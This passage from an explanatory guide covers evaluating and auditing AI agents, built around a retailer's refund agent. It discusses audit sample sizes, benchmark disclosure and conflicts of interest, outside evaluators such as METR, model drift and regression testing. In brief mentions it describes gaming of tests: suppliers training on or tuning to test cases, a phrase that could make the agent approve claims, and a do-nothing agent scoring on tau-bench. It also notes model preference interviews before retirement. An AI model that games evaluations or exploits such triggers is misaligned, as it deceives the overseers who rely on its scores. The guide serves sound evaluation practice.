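The launch announcement included outcomes as well as a count of conversations. Repeat enquiries are a good measure for customer service because they show whether the first answer worked. But the comparison with staff is weak unless the assistant and staff handled similar questions. If the assistant took the simpler two thirds of conversations and passed on the rest, shorter conversations and equal satisfaction would be unsurprising. A month is also too short to show whether customers with unusual problems eventually give up and leave. Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the decline in his later remarks, so outsiders cannot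 tell how far quality fell or in which kinds of case.

### Whose performance it is

When staff correct an agent's drafts, the quality of the finished work reflects both the agent and the staff. Suppose the refund agent drafts decisions on all 2,000 partial or late refunds in a month and gets 80% right. If staff correct 70% of the 400 errors and never make a correct draft wrong, 94% of the final decisions are right. The retailer should use the 94% to judge how well the agent and staff perform together, and the 80% to decide whether the agent could work alone. It can measure both by saving each draft along with the final decision.

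The result should also include the staff's time. At two minutes per check and six per correction, they would spend about 95 hours on these refunds. If deciding a request from scratch also takes six minutes, they would need 200 hours without the agent. The agent therefore saves about 105 hours a month, even though it drafts every decision.

The people who do that checking may get no credit for it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the target counted only merged work. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this coarse measure of quality would miss code that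 works now but is hard to maintain later.

In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had received no outside review or comment. Counting such work as approved would give the AI credit for passing a check that may never have happened.

The retailer should change how it appraises its refund staff when their work changes. An employee who spends the morning checking drafts will close fewer requests of her own, and the ones she handles will probably be harder. The retailer also shouldn't blame her for every error she misses if its schedule allows only 20 seconds per draft.

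### Job descriptions and reviews for agents

Some companies have started to manage agents the way they manage employees. Most published examples come from companies with something to sell. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One* describes Asymbl, a company with about 170 employees and 200 agents, some of which run on Salesforce's software. Asymbl writes job descriptions and performance targets for its agents. Each week, its sales staff review, line by line, the emails of an agent that contacts potential customers, and a manager rewrites the agent's instructions when it misses a goal.

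Salesforce reports a return of 3,789% on that sales agent and $5 million in "productivity impact" from all of Asymbl's agents in 2025. These are a vendor's claims about a customer, and Salesforce doesn't explain how the figures were calculated or provide a comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the potential customers would have agreed to a meeting without the agent.

Some of the practices are sensible whether or not the figures are right. Graders can use a written job description to see what the agent is supposed to do, and people who know the work can read the agent's output each week to find faults in tone or judgement that a count of meetings would miss. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce recommends putting checks at the riskiest steps, such as actions that nobody can undo. She also advises companies to look at whether customers reopen cases, as well as the share resolved.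 The employee analogy is less useful for deciding what to do after a bad review, because coaching an agent means changing its instructions, tools or model, and the retailer must then test it again.

### Auditing live work

Once the agent acts alone, complaints will mostly reveal underpayments, as in Kerr's insurance example, so the retailer also needs to check a random sample. Suppose it audits 200 of the month's 10,000 refunds and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is

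(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

The probability of a clean audit falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so the clean audit is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 serious errors a month. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. Lowering it to 0.1%, or 10 serious errors a month, would require checking about 3,000 cases without finding a serious error, which is 100 hours of work at two minutes each. The retailer could spread the checks over 15 months, but only if the agent's performance does not change during that time.

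The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises to about 2.1%, or 210 serious errors a month. Auditors should not review cases they approved themselves, and they should check a sample of the staff's decisions in the same way.

Auditing risky cases more heavily makes sense when the retailer can identify them in advance and errors in them are more frequent or more expensive. To estimate the total loss as precisely as possible from a fixed number of audits, it should make the number of audits of each type proportional to

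*N*ₖ*c*ₖ√(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)),

where *N*ₖ is the number of requests of that type, and *c*ₖ and *p*ₖ are its cost per error and success rate, as before. If the agent handles all three types of request at the success rates and costs used earlier, the 200 audits divide as follows.

| Request type | Audits in proportion to volume | Audits weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 140 | 21 |
| Partial or late | 40 | 43 |
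| Dispute | 20 | 136 |

Weighting the audits by risk cuts the margin of error on the monthly loss from about $45,000 to about $20,000 without increasing the number of audits. As with the test sample, the retailer must then weight the results by each type's real share of requests. Otherwise the agent's error rate would appear to be about 39% instead of 12.5%.

The retailer should still audit enough simple refunds, because it may be wrong about which cases are risky. If auditors checked only 21 simple refunds and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 13%, or more than 900 errors a month. If customers discovered that a certain phrase makes the agent approve any small claim, the losses would appear among the simple refunds, which auditors would rarely check. Auditing a random sample of at least perhaps 60 simple refunds a month would lower that limit to about 5%.

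## Deciding what to publish and who may check or contest the result

Once the retailer has its test scores and audit results, it has to decide how much of the evidence to share. Suppliers need to know the criteria, and the refund staff need to see some of the cases before they can object that the test misrepresents their work. But suppliers can game any test cases the retailer publishes.

### How much four tests publish

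The designers of public tests face the same conflict and have settled it very differently.

| Test | Public tasks | Share | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 of 480 | 100% | Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers |
| GDPval | 220 of 1,320 | 17% | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | 150 of 1,490 | 10% | Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley |
| Remote Labor Index | 10 of 240 | 4% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |

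Publishing tasks lets outsiders find faults. Brand and Burnham found that some GDPval tasks were out of date, which they could not have done if OpenAI had not released them. They also tried every web link in the public tasks and found two tasks with dead links. For the Remote Labor Index, they had ten projects to examine when they tried to explain why the work took people so long.

Publication also lets others run a test. Artificial Analysis built its version of GDPval from the 220 public tasks, so buyers can compare models without relying on OpenAI. However, the version that Brand and Burnham describe used a model to compare AI systems and included no human work, so it could not confirm OpenAI's figures for how often AI matches a professional.

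Sun and colleagues keep 1,017 tasks of Agents' Last Exam private to prevent models from being trained on them, and another 323 were still awaiting quality checks when they described the benchmark. They report that the public tasks are representative of the whole pool, which matters because outsiders judge the private tasks by the public ones. The ten public projects of the Remote Labor Index can hardly represent its variety, but Scale Labs has also released the software graders use to view the work, so outsiders can at least examine that part of the procedure.

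### A middle course

The retailer could publish its refund policy, the criteria and their weights, the rule for selecting cases, and perhaps 20 marked examples with the reasons for each mark. It would keep the 200 test cases private but let an outside body inspect them. Even if nobody could train on old refund requests, the retailer would have to withhold most of them because they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints.

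If a test is private, nobody else can verify the score. Outsiders could examine τ-bench's tasks and grading program, which is how they found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. A similar fault in a private test could go unnoticed for years.

An inspector can meet part of this objection by checking that the retailer followed its sampling rule, running a do-nothing agent, and re-marking a random selection of cases. If the inspector re-marked 60 of the 200 cases and agreed with every mark, up to about 5% of the marks could still be wrong. That is good enough for most purposes, but everyone else has to trust the inspector's competence and independence.

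The retailer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file before testing starts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The inspector can recalculate the hash later to check that the retailer did not swap hard cases for easy ones after seeing the results. The hash does not show that the original cases were fair.

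Held-out cases also lose some secrecy the first time the retailer uses them. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives every test request, though not the answer key. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping these requests or training on them.

When a score decides a contract, the middle course is better than full publication because suppliers have so much to gain from training on the cases. A research group that wants others to find faults in a new test may reasonably publish everything and accept that the scores will become less reliable.

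### Developers who test their own products

OpenAI designed GDPval, ran its own and its rivals' models on it, and published the results. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not make the results false. The first published results put a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, ahead of GPT-5. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot see which choices OpenAI made or which results it left out. They can examine a sixth of GDPval's tasks, but GDPval v2 is internal to OpenAI.

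A dispute over FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, shows how a developer's involvement can damage trust in a score even without evidence of cheating. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test and that its creator, Epoch AI, had kept this quiet until the day of the announcement. A contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about OpenAI's funding.

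Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes OpenAI's rights to the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. A rival's model could therefore be tested on problems that OpenAI had been able to study in advance.

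In its first reply to the complaint, which appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It also referred to the held-out set as if it already existed, while the later statement described the set as unfinished. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score before testing the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

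Outsiders cannot check a developer's verbal promise not to train on the test problems. Even a developer that keeps the promise can raise its score by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Holding some problems back from the developer helps with both, but with 50 held-out problems, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the test could reveal a large advantage from access to the other problems but would probably miss a small one.

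Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It acknowledged that its agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so it could have told them earlier. The retailer should make the same disclosure if a supplier pays for any part of its test.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

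The evaluator is even closer to the system when Anthropic measures how much of Anthropic's research and development Claude has taken over. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Claude leads a piece of work, at level AL4, if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages.

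Evidence on model judges suggests that models may favour their own work, and outsiders cannot see the records. The boundary between levels is also a matter of judgement. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, or above. The index counts only the 26% above AL3, so at least 64% was at AL3. Moving a tenth of that work up one level would raise the index to about 32%.

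Anthropic's interests could bias the result in either direction, because a high figure advertises Claude but also strengthens the case for regulating the company. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, the rise since February is more informative than the level, because a consistent bias would affect both months.

Anthropic could have people outside the company rate a random sample of the same records without knowing which month they came from. It could also use figures that need less interpretation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including capital's share of R&D spending, which would rise if a company spent more on computing and less on staff. But spending is a very indirect measure of who does the research, so it would work better as a check on the index than as a replacement.

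### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also wrote an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism may have had some effect.

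In a later assessment, METR examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing evidence.

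Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, though readers still have to take much of the conclusion on trust. They are trusting METR rather than Anthropic, which is better because METR has less to gain from the answer.

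One example suggests that such access can reveal where a public report is accurate but vague. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had made its research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but a reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

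### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Ordinary testers mostly see a finished model, but embedded evaluators can also follow its training and talk to the people who built it.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question these as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers do narrower work and need the company's approval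 to publish.

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it and who selects it, as well as on what it can access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. The arrangement is also voluntary, and each company chooses its own evaluators, so a company that dislikes a report could invite a different evaluator next time.

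These evaluators study whether AI systems and their developers are safe, so a retailer can learn very little from their work about how well an agent handles refunds. The retailer can copy the better features of the arrangement in its own test. It could choose the inspector jointly with the suppliers and refund staff, split the inspector's fee among the suppliers, and agree in the contract that the inspector may publish unfavourable findings.

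### What a report should contain

Readers who cannot see the tasks depend heavily on the description of the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident in the results. A buyer could ask a supplier for the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| System version | Model, version, date, effort setting and permissions |
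| Harness | Name, version and tools, and who configured it |
| Budget | Limits on time, spending and attempts, and what the system used |
| Task source | Where the cases came from, the period they cover, how the evaluator drew them, and how many of each type |
| Graders | Who or what they were, their experience, and whether they knew whose work they were marking |
| Agreement | Agreement for each type of case, with kappa and the share of work that passed |
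| Exclusions | How many cases, why, and the score if the system had failed them all |
| Failed runs | Crashes, time-outs, refusals and gamed cases, and any earlier attempts |
| Funding | Who paid, who owns the tasks, who saw them beforehand, and who could block publication |

The evaluator should also give a margin of error and say whether it applies only to the test cases or to future work. NIST's guidance recommends making this distinction.

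Scale Labs' page on the Remote Labor Index covers more of these items than many announcements do, but a careful reader may still need more. The page gives a spending limit of $30 per project, yet it also lists a score for Fable 5, which had a limit of $150. Each score needs its own test conditions beside it, because a general statement of conditions goes out of date.

The page also gives 94.4% agreement between graders, but readers would need the pass rate among the projects on which Scale Labs measured agreement to interpret that figure. The best system at the launch completed only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

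Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the scores, but readers can work one out from the counts. Fable 5's 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Scale Labs says it bases the scores on the 230 private projects alone, but GPT-5.5's 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240, and no whole number of successes out of 230 would give that score. Including the ten public projects probably makes little difference, but printing "15 of 240" would have made the discrepancy obvious.

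### What the law requires

The law requires very little of this for an ordinary refund agent. Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers must design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's stricter rules apply to a list of high-risk uses. Once these rules take effect, suppliers will have to state a high-risk system's accuracy in the buyer's instructions, and employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

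Because deciding refunds is not on the list, the retailer could use the agent without publishing its error rate. But if it used a model to grade its employees' replies for the comparison, that model might fall under the stricter rules, since evaluating workers is on the list.

Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions about matters such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. This rule also fits the refund agent poorly, because if a manager reads the test results and decides to close the refund desk, a person has made the decision, even though AI does the work afterwards. Neither law clearly entitles the staff to see the comparison that led to their job losses, or a losing supplier to see how the retailer marked its agent. The retailer can grant both rights in its contracts and staff agreements.

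### Challenging a mark

A supplier is most likely to challenge the answer key. Suppose the key lists refusing a refund as correct because the customer returned the goods on day 34, but the policy allows extra time when the courier is late. After the scored attempt, the supplier should receive the cases its agent failed and the reasons for each mark, so that it can find such errors. If showing the cases would spoil the test for later use, the inspector can examine them on the supplier's behalf.

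A correction has to apply to every system and employee that handled the case. Otherwise the supplier that complains gains an advantage over a rival whose agent gave the same answer. The retailer should also recalculate the estimated monthly loss, because one corrected dispute can change it noticeably even when the overall success rate barely moves.

Suppliers will contest only the marks that lower their agents' scores. Suppose an agent decides 40 of 80 disputes correctly, and graders wrongly fail 4 of those and wrongly pass 4 of the others. The errors cancel out, and the agent scores 50%, as it should. If the supplier gets the 4 unfair failures overturned and nobody checks the passes, the score rises to 55%. The retailer can prevent this by re-marking a random sample of passes whenever it reviews contested failures, and re-marking all the passes if the sample contains errors.

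Customers usually care about their own refund, not the agent's score, so each customer should have an easy way to reach a person who can reverse the agent's decision. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, and a refused $20 refund may not qualify. When a customer wins an appeal, the retailer should record the agent's decision as an error, even if an earlier audit passed it. The retailer cannot rely on appeals to measure fairness, because customers who write in halting English may be the least likely to appeal.

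An employee may object that she got harder cases than the agent, or that a grader misread her reply. She should be able to see her own cases and marks, but the published report should give only the team's results. The retailer should not use the test to rank individuals, because individual scores are too imprecise. If ten employees share the 200 requests, each handles 20, and a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

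For all three groups, the retailer needs to name someone to decide challenges, and that person must not have set the original mark or argued for buying the agent. The retailer should set a deadline, say what evidence counts, and give reasons for each decision. It should postpone any contract or redundancy that depends on the result until the deadline has passed, since a corrected score does little for someone who has already lost her job. A public log of corrections would let readers see whether the retailer accepts only challenges that favour the outcome it wanted. These steps would put Leventhal's rule of correctability into practice.

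### Whether the system is owed anything

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about later models, though it did not promise to act on these. One argument for such steps is that nobody knows whether AI systems have interests, and storing a file and holding an interview take little effort. Anthropic also gave reasons that apply whether or not they do, such as the value of old models for research and the attachment some users feel to them. However, a model trained on human writing can produce a convincing statement of its preferences whether or not it has any, so an interview may reveal almost nothing about its interests. Concern for the system could also distract an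 employer from staff and customers, whom a bad evaluation can certainly harm. None of this is a reason to give the refund agent a higher mark, because having interests would not change whether it paid the customer the right amount.

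## Evaluating again when the system changes

A score applies to one version of an agent doing one kind of work, and both can change within weeks. Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's performance. If the refund agent's success rate in live audits falls by five points, the retailer needs to find the cause before it acts, because a new model won't help if the requests have become harder.

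### Five sources of change

| What changed | How it shows in the data | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Results on old test cases change suddenly | Run the old and new versions on the same cases |
| The harness or a tool | Results also change suddenly, but the same model works as before in another harness | Restore the old harness or tool and rerun the cases |
| The agent's memory | Results change gradually, and copies of the agent with different histories give different answers | Rerun the cases with the memory cleared |
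| The work | Live results change while results on old cases stay the same | Compare the mix of requests, and the results for each type |
| The standard | Marks change although the agent's decisions do not | Re-mark saved decisions under the old criteria |

A change in the mix of requests can be expensive even if the agent handles each type as well as before. Suppose disputes double to 20% of requests and simple refunds fall to 60%. With the earlier success rates for each type, overall success drops from 87.5% to 83%, and the monthly loss rises from $119,500 to $219,000.

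A new standard can have a similar effect on the score. Suppose the retailer decides that every refusal must include a reason, and 20 of the 170 decisions that passed the first test are refusals without one. The score falls from 85% to 75%, although the agent is doing the same work.

If the grader is a model, it can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. The evaluator strongly affected the agents in May 2026, but eight repeat runs in June under the same dated model name showed no effect. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, which is too confident for one small case that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. The retailer can still easily check for such changes by keeping 50 replies that staff have marked and having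 the grader mark them again before each use.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, when it usually answered without any reasoning.

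The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and the fall looked even worse, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version often listed the divisors it needed to check, then answered without checking them. This evidence suggests that the update changed GPT-4's usual guess, and that GPT-4 had little ability to identify primes even before the update.

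Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their own test and still found a large drop. If the March version did as well on the primes as before, its score of 84% means it also got about 70% of the composites right. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those in a range, including even numbers, while the reply left out any with a factor below 30. The March version could probably recognise easy composites but had to guess at hard ones.

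The reply's general point is that a change in a model's behaviour does not prove that it has lost an ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust its behaviour with cheaper training, which can bring out or suppress an ability. For example, the June version of GPT-4 added explanatory text to its code. The first study counted this as a failure because the output would no longer run as it stood, but did not check whether the code itself was correct.

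An employer loses the work either way, as acknowledged in the reply, but the remedy may differ. If a new version of the refund agent writes "20 dollars" where the payment system expects "20.00", every payment fails, but a new instruction may fix it within the hour. If the new version can no longer interpret the policy on late returns, the retailer will probably have to go back to the old version.

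### Drift without a new model

More recent cases show that performance can fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's servers. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code at the time had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

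In spring 2026, the cause was the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour.
- A new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words.

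Anthropic had tested the word limit internally for weeks and found no harm. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

These are a company's own accounts of faults users had noticed, so they cannot show how common such changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a better idea. It reports 37 suspected changes affecting 29 of 189 hosted models, which were checked hourly for more than four months. The method detects changes in the probabilities a model assigns to words, and many such changes may not affect the quality of its work.

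A model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that provide models. All nine offered names for particular versions, but only five documented names that customers could use to stay on one fixed version. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model in the company's published evaluation. Such verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents.

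### Agents that improve on the job

If an agent learns from its work, its score depends on when the evaluator measures it. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and professional work, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. Agents can test their own work and submit drafts to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. Between hour two and hour twelve, Claude Opus 4.8's average score across all tasks rose from 39.0 to 51.3, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4.

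The average score follows a simple curve very closely:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β),

where *t* is the time spent, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. Individual tasks are far less regular. When an agent running on GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points.

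A rising score doesn't by itself show that an agent is learning, because more attempts also give it more chances to succeed by luck. ByteDance's team therefore gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. Experience seems to have helped beyond the effect of repeated attempts, at least for this model on these tasks.

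When to score such a system depends on what the employer receives. If a project has one final result, the evaluator should score it at the employer's real deadline. EdgeBench's curves use the best result so far, which is reasonable if the agent can keep its best draft and discard the rest. The refund agent can't take back last month's bad decisions, so every decision should count from the first day.

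Which agent performs better on average can depend on the length of the contract. Suppose one agent is right 85% of the time throughout, while another starts at 76% and gains 4 percentage points a month until it reaches 92%. After three months, the steady agent is ahead on average, 85% to 80%. After six months they are almost level, and over a year the learning agent averages nearly 89%. The retailer should report early and later results separately, because customers in the first month don't benefit from the later improvement.

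It should also test a copy of the agent with its current memory and delete the copy afterwards. Otherwise the agent may remember the test cases the next time.

Personnel psychologists have long debated similar questions under the name "dynamic criteria". Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985), in *The Concept of Dynamic Criteria*, distinguished three claims: average performance changes over time, workers change places in the ranking, and a selection test becomes better or worse at predicting performance. They thought unreliable measurement could explain much of the apparent evidence for these changes. Deadrick and Madigan (1990), in *Dynamic Criteria Revisited*, followed sewing machine operators and found that their relative performance was more similar in weeks close together than in weeks far apart, which suggests that some of the change was real.

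AI workers can change in all three ways. An update may raise an agent's average, put it ahead of a rival, or make the retailer's original test a poor predictor of its live performance. The psychologists could not bring back last year's version of an employee, but if the retailer still has access to the old agent, it can run both versions on the same cases on the same day.

### Testing an update

The retailer should keep a dated record of the exact model version, harness, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and refund policy. It also needs a regression set, a fixed group of cases to rerun before accepting an update. This set should include every type of request, expensive past errors, and cases that test for blockers such as paying a stranger. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using a fresh set of cases as well. Fresh cases can reveal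 problems with new kinds of request, or show that a supplier has tuned its agent to the regression set.

Suppose an update raises the refund agent's score from 170 to 180 out of 200. It gains 16 cases that the old version got wrong and loses 6 that the old version got right. The paired test from earlier gives

*z* = (16 − 6) / √(16 + 6) = 2.1,

so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But someone still has to read the 6 lost cases. If the gains are 8 simple refunds and 8 partial or late ones, they save $400 at the earlier costs per error. If the losses are all disputes, they cost $1,200. In a month with 50 times as many requests, the better-scoring version would cost the retailer $40,000 more.

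Some of the 22 changed results may be due to chance rather than the update. If the agent had an 85% chance of success on each attempt at every request, two runs of the same version would give different results on about 51 of the 200 cases. The retailer should run the old version twice to see how much its results vary, then repeat the 6 lost cases several times on both versions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Chen and colleagues made a similar check and found that answers from the same version differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Between March and June, 68% of GPT-4's answers changed on a task of counting numbers with a certain property, far more than this variation could explain.

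A supplier may change the model and the instructions together. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, recommends testing each change alone before testing the combination. It also recommends running regression tests continuously, because monitoring crashes and response times will not reveal that a hosted model has become slightly worse.

The retailer should decide beforehand which changes require more than the regression set. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for companies that provide models. A substantial change in ability would require a full new evaluation, measurable drift would require updated documentation, and a changed component, such as a safety filter, would require disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The retailer could use rules like these:

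| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, effort setting or instructions | Regression set and fresh cases, then a full evaluation if the agent loses more than 5 cases |
| Larger payment limit, or a new type of request | Full evaluation |
| New refund policy | New answer key and regression run, then a full evaluation if the policy changes how the agent should decide disputes |
| Unexplained change in regression results or live audits | Return to the old version if possible, then find the cause |
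| Any confirmed blocker | Stop the agent until the supplier has fixed the cause |

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards. A gate works only if the retailer controls when the update arrives, so the contract should require a fixed version and notice of changes, and state how long the old version will remain available. In April 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service, though Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. An update that passes should handle a small random share of requests first, because returning to the old version will not recover refunds already paid to the wrong people.

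### Approving changes in advance

A full evaluation after every small improvement would be expensive and would discourage suppliers from improving their agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Significant changes outside the plan still need a new application.

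For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from more makes of scanner, as long as its accuracy on a specified test does not fall. The plan would not cover using the same software to look for tumours.

The retailer could agree in advance that the supplier may install a new version of the same model if the agent fails no more than 3 regression cases that it previously passed, triggers no blocker and costs no more per request. The supplier would then know the standard, but small losses could accumulate. If the agent failed 3 different cases after each of five updates, every update could pass, yet the agent would be wrong on 15 cases that it used to get right. The retailer should therefore compare each update with the version it originally approved as well as with the version being replaced.

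### When a test becomes too easy

Saturation is the point at which top systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, reached it in little more than a year. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the section appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%). A better system could solve only one more, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

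METR can estimate a system's time horizon only if its task suite has enough tasks so long that the system fails them. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

Faulty tasks can keep even a perfect system from scoring 100% on a test. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If several strong systems fail the same few cases, the retailer should check its answer key before concluding that those cases are difficult.

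Saturation can be good news for an employer. If every agent handles 99% of simple refunds correctly, the retailer can choose among them on price or how well they handle disputes. It can keep the old cases as a regression set, since a sudden drop to 90% would still reveal a fault.

To separate the leading systems again, an evaluator can write new tasks, which takes experts' time. A rotating pool of tasks spreads that work out. Sun and colleagues plan to periodically move some private tasks from Agents' Last Exam into the public set as they retire older public ones. If a test compares AI with people, the evaluator can also use a stronger comparator, such as the best employee instead of the average one. All three remedies change what a score means, so new scores are not directly comparable with old ones.

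### Linking old and new tests

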